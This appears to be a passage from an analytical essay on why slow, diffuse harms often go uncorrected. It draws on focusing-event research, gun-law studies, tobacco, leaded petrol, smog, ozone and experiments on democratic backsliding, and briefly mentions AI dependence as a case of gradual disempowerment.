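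Policy losses between surges make the task harder. Suppose each surge adds 20 units of policy, but budget cuts, abolished agencies or weak enforcement remove a quarter of all existing policy before the next one.

| Surge | Year | Policy needed | Policy in place just after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Third | 30 | 60 | 46 |
| Fourth | 40 | 80 | 55 |

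Policy never exceeds 80 units, however many surges follow, because at that level the quarter lost between surges equals the 20 units each surge adds. The amount needed passes 80 after the fortieth year and keeps rising. Repeated surges can therefore leave more institutions in place each time while policy falls further behind the harm.

These numbers are invented, but the history of environmental policy shows that a strong start does not guarantee steady growth. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe (2010) note that the United States had stricter environmental regulation than Europe in the 1970s, but that the northern European countries overtook it from the early 1990s. Most of the American institutions were still in place, but the United States had not kept up with countries that continued to add to theirs.

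The interval between surges matters as much as their size. If the public in this example became alarmed every five years instead of every ten, with each surge still adding 20 units and a quarter still disappearing between surges, policy would stay ahead of the harm until about the thirtieth year. A sustained campaign, such as the one against tobacco, can shorten the interval by giving people new reasons to pay attention. Without one, when the next surge comes may depend on an accident or disaster that has little to do with how bad the underlying harm has become.

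## How sudden events open chances for policy change

Political scientists have tried to work out which accidents and disasters lead to new laws rather than just headlines. Many of them start from Birkland's definition in *After Disaster* (1997). DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, who include Birkland, call that study the gold standard in research on disaster policy in *During Disaster* (2021). Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract. A potential focusing event has five features.

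- It is sudden. A plane crash comes with no warning, and a hurricane with a few days' notice.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm could follow. An accident that nearly destroys a reactor can qualify even if nobody is hurt.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or on a group of people who share an interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment.

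A gradual, diffuse harm lacks most of these features. It has no specific start date or location, and experts usually know about it long before anyone else does.

### Why events help people who want change

The people who know most about a policy area usually also have the most control over it. A shipping company, its regulator and a few legislators may all know that a type of tanker is unsafe, but none of them may want to raise the matter. When a tanker spills oil, they lose the advantage of knowing first, because the public hears about the spill as soon as they do. Nobody could have planned for it to happen that day, and the company has to explain itself while the oil is still spreading.

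Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes what tends to happen after a sudden event. Striking pictures and sympathetic victims lead reporters to cover it heavily. More attention to a policy usually brings more criticism of it, so the coverage hurts those who want to keep the policy as it is. Groups that want change say that their proposal would have reduced or prevented the damage if government had adopted it. Their opponents try to slow the response. In the terms of Downs's issue-attention cycle, they are trying to delay a decision until the public is less alarmed and has begun to consider the cost.

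Sudden events also concentrate harm that might go unnoticed if it were spread out. A plane crash kills many people at once, while car crashes kill a few at a time in different towns, so aviation has more focusing events than road transport even though flying is safer. Two events close together can have more effect than either would alone, because people can dismiss one accident as a fluke but see a trend in two. John Kingdon, the political scientist who coined the term "focusing event", interviewed American transport specialists over several years. They mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago within about a year of each other.

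### Four kinds of disaster compared

*After Disaster* compares oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. The four led to very different politics.

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, covering beaches, birds and sea mammals in oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which changed the rules for preventing and cleaning up spills. Birkland found that environmental groups testified to congressional committees much more often after the spill and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the subject to the Exxon Valdez.

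By contrast, the nuclear industry's representatives were keen to testify after part of a reactor's fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident had done no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody, so they could present it as proof that the plant's backup systems worked. Opponents of nuclear power drew the opposite conclusion. The two sides had already been far apart, and the accident led to less concrete change than the Exxon Valdez oil spill did.

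Earthquakes and hurricanes both do obvious damage, so visibility can't explain why one has led to much more law than the other. In his lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) lists the differences he thinks matter.

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| **Who presses for prevention** | A large professional community | A small one, with little presence before 2004 |
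| **Warning** | None, which adds to the dread | Enough for people to prepare and leave |
| **Where they strike** | Several large ones in one place | Relatively few, with scattered effects |
| **What prevention requires** | Engineering | Limits on land use, which are generally unpopular |
| **Ability to apply lessons** | High | Lower |

The professional community took decades to form. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters denied that California had a serious earthquake problem, while scientists founded the Seismological Society of America. Boosters still denied the problem after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925, though some local officials accepted that building codes had to change. California passed a law requiring safer school buildings only after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, which damaged the Los Angeles area. Structural engineering then grew into a discipline.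 Within two years of an earthquake in 1971, the state passed laws on fault zones and hospitals. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977, with help from President Carter's science adviser, whereas the equivalent for windstorms dates from 2004.

Florida is a partial exception. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 was so destructive that the state strengthened its building code and set up funds to insure against future storms and reduce their damage.

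Birkland calls natural disaster policy "policy without publics", because technical experts push it forward and there is little organised public demand for it. This partly supports the reply that visible harm brings its own correction. If experts can get a law passed after a disaster, the fourth premise, that people demand action, matters less. But the experts have to exist before the disaster, and a harm that no profession studies has no such group ready to push for a law.

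He also looked at what witnesses told Congress. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief for victims. Witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake did too, while those who mentioned no specific earthquake talked mainly about the national programme to reduce earthquake risk. So recent damage shifted discussion towards relief even on earthquakes, the field with the best record of learning.

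### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda explains why an organised community matters so much. He argued that three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time but develop independently.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should deal with. People notice them through statistics such as the unemployment rate, complaints about existing programmes, or events. In the policy stream, officials, academics and campaigners work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone has a use for them. The politics stream covers who holds office, what organised interests want and what politicians think the national mood is.

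A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. In the example of the dangerous road junction, a window opens if a driver hits a child when the council's engineer already has a costed plan for a traffic light and councillors face an election soon. If the engineer has no plan, or the election was last month, the council may express sympathy but take no action. Somebody also has to bring the plan to the meeting and argue that it solves the problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

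DeLeo and colleagues expect the window for policy change to close once the public and the press turn away from the disaster and the recovery. Drafting a good law can easily take longer than the window stays open, so most of the proposals that pass existed before the event.

American law after September 11 is a good example. The Patriot Act made it easier to investigate and prosecute terrorism, and Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The government didn't set up a commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year after they happened. By the time the commission's report came out in 2004, Congress had already passed the Patriot Act and created a new security department. In aviation, the obvious failures were that hijackers had carried weapons past checkpoints and forced their way into cockpits. Congress dealt with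 both, but also took up a wide range of older proposals, including better bomb detection and tighter controls on people who worked around aircraft.

An invented example shows how much a ready proposal can shorten the wait for a law. Suppose a suitable event happens every ten years on average, a workable proposal exists half the time, and politics is favourable half the time, all independently. One event in four then leads to a law, so the average wait is forty years. If campaigners always keep a proposal ready, the average wait falls to twenty years, even though disasters are no more frequent and the public is no more worried.

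Later scholars divided Kingdon's window in two. Signé (2026) describes one version in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Joining a problem to a solution in an "agenda window" produces a proposal, and a separate "decision window" determines whether the proposal becomes law. Vetoes and party majorities matter much more in the decision window, and an event that does a great deal to open the agenda window may do almost nothing to open the decision window.

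Public discussion can also put an issue on the agenda. Signé reports research by Schiff in which discussion of AI on social media drew policymakers' attention only when it was about AI's economic effects, not when it was about ethics.

### Long stability and sudden change

Policy is usually less changeable than Kingdon's account makes it sound. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes a lot in a short time. The stability comes from policy monopolies, in which a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls both the decisions in a policy area and how other people think about it. The monopoly breaks down when outsiders get in, often by taking the issue to a different committee, a court or another level of government.

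If Baumgartner and Jones are right, policy responsiveness (b in the thermostatic model) is close to zero most of the time and high in occasional bursts. Public demand can then build up for years with little effect on policy.

Baumgartner and Jones's study of American nuclear power is also a reason not to give events too much credit. The Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress had run the field together, and most people thought of nuclear power as cheap, plentiful and safe. By the mid-1970s, it had come to be seen as a risky technology that needed careful control. Several committees now claimed a say, and a new regulator had replaced the commission, whose job had been to promote the industry. Baumgartner and Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people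 believe killed it.

This case partly supports the reply, because policy changed direction without a famous disaster. It also means that a list of disasters followed by new laws is weak evidence that the disasters caused the laws. Some of those laws would have passed anyway, and the list leaves out disasters that no law followed. A better test compares places where an event happened with similar places where it did not.

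### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin made that comparison in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019, final version 2020). They counted a shooting as a mass shooting if it killed at least four people other than the attacker, at least three of them outside the attacker's family, and was unrelated to gangs or other crime. There were 169 such shootings between 1989 and 2014. They also collected every firearm bill in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, which came to 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws.

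Luca and colleagues then compared the change in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with the change over the same period in other states. Because nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, legislation in the states that had one should otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere. They checked this in several ways. Of the 32 state characteristics they examined, only unemployment helped to predict a shooting, and made-up shootings assigned at random had no effect on legislation.

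A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills in the state where it happened by 15 per cent in the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3 per cent. An hour of gun-related coverage on the networks' evening news was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but deadlier shootings get more coverage, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of coverage from that of deaths.

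Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths in this period. Luca and colleagues estimate that about 125 people would have to die in separate gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. They call the figure imprecise, and the two groups of victims differ in other ways that may affect how legislators respond. Even so, the gap is large and consistent with the idea that sudden harm prompts more legislation than gradual harm.

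What became law depended on who controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| **Bills introduced** | +48% | +11%, not statistically significant |
| **Laws enacted** | +32% | +7%, not statistically significant |
| **Laws that loosen gun restrictions** | +115% | A fall, not statistically significant |
| **Laws that tighten gun restrictions** | No significant effect | No significant effect |

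The number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled under Republicans, and the researchers found no reliable increase in laws that tightened them under either party. In Florida, for example, the legislature voted to let more teachers carry guns in school after the 2018 Parkland shooting. A state representative said the measure "allows the good guys to stop the bad".

The study's results on whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions are its least certain. The researchers paid two people per law to read a summary of it, and used only the laws that both readers classed as loosening or tightening, which were 37 per cent of the total. The estimates for tightening are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, the number of laws tightening restrictions did increase under both parties, but this finding rests on eleven cases.

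Organisation probably explains some of the pattern. Luca and colleagues cite earlier research in which supporters of gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters and give money, and groups favouring gun control had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Republican legislators may also have believed that more guns would make people safer. The researchers could not tell which mattered more, but they found that the response was no different in states where more people seemed to own guns.

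The balance may have shifted since then. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that campaigners for gun control are now better organised and will be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever guns are in the news. By then, more than 400 cities and towns had also passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

The same event can support opposite corrections. After a school shooting, people who blame easy access to guns will want fewer guns, while people who think schools are defenceless will want armed teachers. Birkland once assumed that an event narrows the argument about causes, but he now doubts it. He and Regina Lawrence studied school shootings and found that the press and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and underfunded schools, among other things. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties for school shooters and funding for school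 security, partly because these measures were within its power. It cannot easily restrict films and games, and it does not run the schools.

### Votes for relief, but not for preparation

Politicians may also have an electoral reason to respond to a disaster's damage without reducing the risk of future damage. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared data on American natural disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

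Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters' behaviour gives officials a reason to spend too little on disaster preparation. If a president spends $10 million on relief after a flood, the families who receive it know that they did and can vote accordingly. Spending the same amount on preparation would prevent about $150 million of damage, but the people it protects may never learn that they were at risk.

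A focusing event worsens this imbalance by creating victims, which produces many votes for relief. But it also reduces the imbalance by giving advocates of prevention a hearing they would not otherwise get. California built up its earthquake laws, even though there is little sign that voters asked for them, because engineers and scientists pressed for them on the public's behalf after each earthquake.

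### A disaster that arrived slowly

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 only partly fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although commentators in 2020 often called it one. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first known cases of spread within American communities came in late February. The virus was also not confined to one place, and people did not all learn of it at the same time. American health officials were preparing for it in early January, but widespread news coverage did not begin until February and March.

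COVID-19 nevertheless took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases worldwide. An additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more stories in the newspaper. These percentages are probably too low, because coefficients from the type of model they used are normally on a logarithmic scale. Read that way, they would mean that entries doubled and stories rose about thirtyfold. The data also cover only nine months of the pandemic.

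For SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003, about 685 more cases were associated with 16 per cent more entries in the *Record*. COVID-19 had roughly four times that effect, on the same scale, for about 2,500 times as many cases. Attention rises far more slowly than the number of people harmed, as it did in American television coverage of foreign disasters.

Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, including one worth $2 trillion. They paid for tests, treatment, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses. Congress revised the loan scheme after businesses complained about its rules, so it could learn from its mistakes. But none of the eleven laws was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected reform to come once the emergency was over, and they stress that they were writing during it.

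They suggest asking how fast the signs of harm build up and how long the harm lasts, instead of dividing sudden events from slow trends.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs build up quickly** | SARS in 2003, and most natural disasters. Attention jumps and then fades, and government learns little. | COVID-19. Attention lasts, several windows open, and most of the new law is relief. |
| **Signs build up gradually** | Ebola outbreaks in the 1990s and 2000s. American policymakers hardly noticed. | Avian flu from 2003. Officials had time to prepare. |

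The last of these, avian flu, is the most encouraging for the reply. It never became a pandemic in people, but its slow spread gave American officials time to reconsider how they would manage an emergency and to change the law on vaccine liability. They prepared for the hazard but did not remove its causes. Still, the government acted on a gradual threat without waiting for a disaster.

COVID-19 offers less reassurance about slow harms. It developed more slowly than an earthquake, but it grew from a few dozen cases to a global emergency in about three months. It also produced daily counts of the sick and the dead, and DeLeo and colleagues note that the public paid most attention when these counts passed a round number such as 100,000 deaths. A harm that builds up over thirty years and that nobody counts would be an extreme case in the gradual row of the table.

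### Whether people become numb

If people get used to disasters, later ones will create fewer chances for policy change. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* reports a test of a similar idea, using Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest over the year was significantly lower for the hurricanes during the pandemic, and it did not recover afterwards. The study attributes the fall to the information overload, false claims and political division that came with COVID-19, which it says made people less responsive to events and to the stories campaigners tell about them.

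Six hurricanes in each period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people they threaten. Some people may also have switched to following storms on social media, which Google's count doesn't include. The fall during the pandemic could have happened because a bigger story displaced hurricanes. That explanation fits the fall afterwards less well, so the later fall is stronger evidence for numbness. But the study compares periods rather than following the same people through successive hurricanes, so it can't show that repetition caused the decline.

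Repeated disasters can also open policy windows. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan in which single disasters tended not to do so, but an accumulation of them did, as officials gained experience with the problems the disasters exposed. Disasters in neighbouring areas sometimes had the same effect. California's earthquakes fit this pattern. The public may therefore become less interested with each disaster while experts, where there are any, become better prepared. Whether the next disaster leads to a law depends on which change is larger.

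### When an event exposes a slow harm

One argument is that slow harms get corrected through sudden events. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal harm as well as events that cause it. Much of Hurricane Andrew's damage in Florida came from years of shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code, and the storm exposed these failures across thousands of houses at once. The London smog of 1952 similarly made the harm from coal smoke visible. On this view, a slow harm can be corrected even if it isn't noticeable every day, as long as it occasionally causes something dramatic.

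For a sudden disaster to lead to the correction of a slow harm, the harm must be able to cause such a disaster. Badly built houses can, but a falling share of national income may not. People must then attribute the disaster to the trend rather than to bad luck or one careless person. DeLeo and colleagues note that officials can escape blame by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the event. Some accounts of the Exxon Valdez spill blamed a drunk captain, while others called it an act of God. Finally, the proposal that is ready must address the trend. A law that raises building standards does this, but paying for a new roof doesn't make the next house built any stronger.

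Gradual disempowerment could plausibly produce events of this kind. Suppose a ministry has spent ten years automating its decisions on welfare benefits, and one week a fault stops payments to two million people. The failure is sudden and concentrated, everyone learns of it at the same time, and it reveals that the ministry no longer employs anyone who could do the work by hand. This creates a chance to reconsider how much the state should rely on AI. But the most readily available proposal would probably be a second automated system as a backup. That would prevent a repeat of the same breakdown but make the ministry more dependent on AI.

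## Slow harms that were corrected and slow harms that were not

Governments have corrected some slow harms after a disaster and others without one. Cigarettes, coal smoke, leaded petrol and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer all did damage for years before governments controlled them. The delay between experts' warnings and the main correction ranged from thirteen years to more than seventy.

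### Tobacco and leaded petrol

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States reported that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. The American tobacco companies answered in January 1954 with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into whether smoking was harmful. In 1958 only 44 per cent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. By 1968, four years after a report by the US Surgeon General confirmed the link, 78 per cent did.

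Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Most of the stricter laws came after campaigners had won over non-smokers. Studies published from 1981 linked other people's smoke to lung cancer, so smoking at work came to be seen as a harm to colleagues as well as a risk smokers took themselves. Cities and states began to ban smoking indoors. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12 per cent in 2022.

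No disaster caused the correction on smoking. The nearest thing to a sudden event was the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which officials released on a Saturday so that it would get wide coverage in the Sunday newspapers. But the correction was very slow. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had caused more than 20 million premature deaths among Americans in the fifty years since that report.

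A sudden, visible disaster did not stop the harm from leaded petrol. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924 five workers who made the compound at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, some of them after violent delirium. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York City banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good reason for a ban, and recommended that the government keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926. The government did not carry out the studies, and a scientist paid by the industry produced most of the research for the next four decades.

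The deaths had drawn attention to the danger to plant workers, which the companies could reduce with better ventilation. The larger harm was to everyone who breathed exhaust, and nobody had measured it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as they naturally would. Research in the 1970s linked fairly low doses to poorer learning in children.

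Efforts to reduce smog helped to end the use of leaded petrol in the United States. From 1975, new American cars needed catalytic converters to meet smog limits, and lead ruins the converters. Carmakers therefore needed unleaded petrol, whatever they thought about children's health. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. In 1985, regulators used that result to justify much tighter limits on lead in petrol, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

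### London's smoke and the ozone layer

Londoners had complained about coal smoke since at least the seventeenth century. By 1880 the city's death registers showed that deaths rose sharply during thick fogs, and in 1898 campaigners founded a society against coal smoke. Parliament passed laws against factory smoke but left household fires alone, though they produced much of the smoke. People liked open fires, and a ban would have meant replacing millions of grates.

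From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London. Officials put the number of deaths at about 4,000. Researchers later estimated about 12,000 by including deaths in the following weeks that the government had blamed on influenza. The government was slow to respond. Harold Macmillan, the minister for housing, privately advised his colleagues to set up a committee, saying that they could not do very much but could seem to be very busy. But the committee recommended a law, a backbench member of Parliament introduced his own bill to make the government act, and the government passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Councils could now forbid smoke from homes in particular areas, and public money covered most of the cost of converting a fireplace. Another smog killed about 700 people in London in 1962, but smoke fell steadily as households changed fuel.

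Ozone depletion is the fastest of the four cases, and the only one in which scientists predicted the harm before anyone observed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Attention then faded, and world production of CFCs rose again in the 1980s as industry found other uses for them.

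In May 1985 three British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third. They could show this because staff there had taken the same measurement since the 1950s. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs. They strengthened it to a complete phase-out in 1990 and 1992.

Whether the Antarctic ozone hole made the treaty possible is disputed. Governments had begun negotiating before they knew about the hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that delegates set it aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Scientists established the cause soon after the signing, so the hole is a more convincing explanation for the phase-out than for the original treaty.

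| | Tobacco (United States) | Coal smoke (London) | Leaded petrol (United States) | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts raised the alarm** | 1950 | By 1880 | 1920s, with much stronger evidence from 1965 | 1974, as a forecast |
| **Public concern rose** | 1950s and 1960s | After December 1952 | Briefly in 1924, then in the 1970s | 1974 to 1975, and again after 1985 |
| **What set off correction** | Research, the 1964 report and long campaigns | A smog lasting five days | Catalytic converters, and evidence of harm to children | The forecast, then the Antarctic hole |
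| **Main correction** | Advertising ban in 1971, then indoor bans | Clean Air Act, 1956 | Phase-out from 1975 to 1996 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| **Delay after the first alarm** | 21 years to the advertising ban, over 40 to most indoor bans | About 75 years | About 50 years to the start, 70 to the end | 13 years |
| **Damage** | More than 20 million early deaths from 1964 to 2014 | 4,000 to 12,000 deaths in one smog, and many more before it | On a 2022 estimate, 824 million IQ points lost among Americans alive in 2015 | A yearly Antarctic hole that should close in the 2060s |

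### What the corrected cases share

Measurements linked each of the four harms to a cause. Death registers, blood tests and an instrument in Antarctica recorded changes that no individual could have noticed. Each cause was also an easily named product or fuel, so a law could restrict it without fundamentally changing how people lived.

Three of the four harms came from products that had good substitutes. Londoners could burn smokeless fuel or switch to gas and electricity, refiners could make unleaded petrol, and chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs. Smokers had nothing comparable, which may be one reason tobacco killed so many people after the evidence was clear.

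Each correction also had organised backers, though often for reasons of their own. Doctors and health charities campaigned against smoking for decades. Carmakers wanted unleaded petrol to protect their catalytic converters. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, when it faced the prospect of American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. In these cases, political pressure to end a diffuse harm became more concentrated because a few organisations had a great deal to gain from ending it.

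Comparing leaded petrol in 1925 and 1975 suggests that, of these features, good measurements and the support of a powerful industry mattered most. In 1925 the cause was already obvious, engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job as lead, and workers had died in a way that shocked the public. But nobody could measure what small doses did to the general public, and a handful of public health scientists faced some of the largest companies in the country. In 1975 there was no dramatic event, but scientists had good measurements and a powerful industry needed the lead removed.

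Only London's smoke seems to have needed a sudden event to be corrected, and the smog may only have brought the national law forward. Manchester had opened its first smokeless zone in the spring of 1952, months before the smog. The discovery of the ozone hole probably made the correction faster and stricter. Tobacco and leaded petrol were corrected without a disaster, but this took far longer than it did for ozone, and far more people were harmed in the meantime.

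### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call slow harms that governments fail to deal with "creeping crises". A threat to something that most of a society values develops over a long period and across many places, and smaller incidents give warning of it. Attention rises and falls, and the authorities deal with only part of the problem. An ordinary crisis has a recognisable start and finish, while a creeping one can simmer for decades, become acute, and then keep simmering. They think that an accumulation of such crises can also erode public trust in institutions.

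Their later book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, includes a case study of antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to the drugs that used to kill them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in 1945. In 2019 resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths worldwide. Hospital outbreaks of "superbugs" occasionally make the news, but journalists rarely say who is to blame or what should be done, and attention soon moves to containing the outbreak. A few countries have acted firmly, but most have done much less. Sweden banned the use of antibiotics to fatten farm animals in 1986, twenty years before the European Union did.

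Antibiotic resistance lacks most of what the four corrected harms had. Millions of prescriptions and farms contribute to it, each adding almost nothing to the total. Doctors can't simply switch to another product, because companies have developed few new antibiotics. Many countries record resistant infections poorly, and when someone dies of one after an operation, the family may never hear the word "resistance". So there is no large group of people who know they are its victims.

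The concept of a creeping crisis describes this pattern well but can't show how common it is, because an inadequate response is part of the definition. Smoking would have qualified in 1960, but any slow harm that government deals with properly is excluded. Researchers who studied only creeping crises would conclude that slow harms are never corrected, and those who studied only famous environmental laws would conclude the opposite.

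### Small steps against democracy

In the cases above, the public kept its power to demand a correction. People who breathed coal smoke, for example, could still vote. Democratic erosion is different because the harm is the loss of that power. Elected leaders weaken the courts, the press or the rules for elections one step at a time, and each step can make it harder for voters to object to the next.

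Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested how Americans respond to such a series of steps. In January 2024 he asked 4,234 adults to imagine a governor of their own state who shared their views on tax, schools, immigration and marijuana, and who belonged to their party if they had one. In the scenario, the governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states hold before an official's term ends.

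For three of the four groups, the six actions all violated democratic principles, and an earlier survey had ranked them by how harmful they seemed. The mildest was barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help run elections. The worst was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control. One group saw the actions from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and a third in a mixed order. The fourth group read about a governor who did controversial but legitimate things, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

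When the governor began with the mildest violation, 30 per cent of respondents voted for removal straight away, and 46 per cent had done so at least once by the second action. When the governor began with the worst, the figures were 52 per cent and about 68 per cent. By the sixth action the order no longer mattered, and just over 80 per cent in each group had voted for removal at least once.

This gives more support to the idea that visible harm brings its own correction than most earlier research did, which had found that few Americans would abandon their own party's candidate to protect democracy. But 60 per cent of the fourth group also voted at least once to remove a governor who had not violated democratic principles. The violations therefore account for about 21 percentage points of the final figure, and much of the rest may reflect how easy it is to vote against an imaginary governor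 when asked six times. Yeung also counted people from the first time they voted for removal, so the 80 per cent in the final figure may not all have wanted the governor gone at the same time.

The order of the violations matters more than the similar final totals suggest. In the experiment, none of the governor's actions affected the recall itself. When voters have six chances to remove the governor, starting with the mildest violation only delays removal. If the second action had abolished the recall, there would have been only two votes. A governor who started with the mildest violation would have survived both, because no more than 46 per cent could have voted for removal in either. A governor who started with the worst would have lost the first vote by 52 to 48.

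However, the governor did no better with a cautious start than with the mixed order, as the difference between those two groups was small enough to be chance. A leader does not seem to need to plan escalation carefully, as long as the first move isn't the most alarming one.

### Whether people recognise a preparatory step

Clayton looked at an earlier stage, when a government changes a rule that it could later abuse. In August 2022 she asked 2,914 American adults to read about a state whose legislature had given itself the power to review the vote count and accept or reject the result. Some respondents read only that, while others also read that the party in charge then lost its majority, claimed with very little evidence that the election had been rigged, and used the new power to throw out the result. A control group read about a harmless measure.

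In a second experiment that autumn, Clayton had 2,694 people read about the new power but not about its abuse. Some also read a statement from a politician who said the measure would strengthen democracy.

| What people read | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the action |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| A harmless measure | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The new power | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The new power and its abuse | 75.1% | About a third |
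| **Second experiment** | | |
| The new power | 68% | 34% |
| The new power, defended as a way to prevent voter fraud | 53% | 49% |
| The new power, defended as a way to protect voting rights | 55% | 43% |

Clayton describes the preparatory step as substantially less threatening to people than the power grab, but the gap is only about 10 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of respondents saw the danger without being told what the step led to. Support for the same measure, described in the same words, differed by about as much between her two samples, at 44.5 per cent in August and 34 per cent in the autumn. In addition, 44 per cent of people saw a threat in the harmless measure, so some of the alarm about the real threat may be general distrust of politicians.

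The politician's reassurance lowered the share who saw a threat by 13 to 15 points, a larger effect than hiding the outcome had. This may not hold everywhere. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* reports similar experiments with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland, in which respondents were surprisingly resistant to such justifications.

In both studies, people were much more forgiving of their own side. In Clayton's first experiment, support for an action was 25 to 45 points higher when the respondent's own party was responsible. About half of the respondents supported a power grab by their own party. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* (2026) found the same division in Poland. Whichever party proposed to change the checks on government, its supporters thought its intentions were good and its opponents thought they were bad.

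Committed defenders of democracy can also disagree about whether it is under threat. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls this regime uncertainty. An opposition politician may wonder whether a new law on judges is an attack on the constitution or just a bad policy from an elected government. Lawyers, journalists and party leaders are the people most likely to warn about democratic erosion, as doctors did about smoking. If they disagree about whether there is a threat, the public has little basis for judging.

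### Disapproval without a change of vote

Noticing a violation is not enough if people vote the same way afterwards. Jacob's *Citizens as a democratic safeguard* reports an experiment in Poland that followed the order of a real election. Participants chose between a candidate from Law and Justice, the national-conservative party then in government, and one from the liberal Civic Coalition, and then learned who had won. Some who had backed the winner were told that the new office-holder had refused to let other parties have members on the electoral commission. Some who had backed the loser were told that their candidate would not concede. Everyone then said how they would vote next time.

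People disapproved of what their candidate had done, but it made little or no difference to their vote. This was true even of well-informed and strongly liberal voters, who disapproved the most.

Jacob's result seems to contradict Yeung's because the two studies asked people to give up different things. Yeung's respondents could remove the governor without choosing a replacement, while Jacob's could reject their candidate only by letting the other party win. Suppose a voter rates her own candidate at 70 out of 100 and the rival at 30. If a violation takes 25 points off her candidate's score, he is still 15 points ahead. She would vote for a recall if she expected a replacement from her own party, and against one if she expected the rival to take over. The more voters dislike the other party, the more violations a leader can commit before losing their support.

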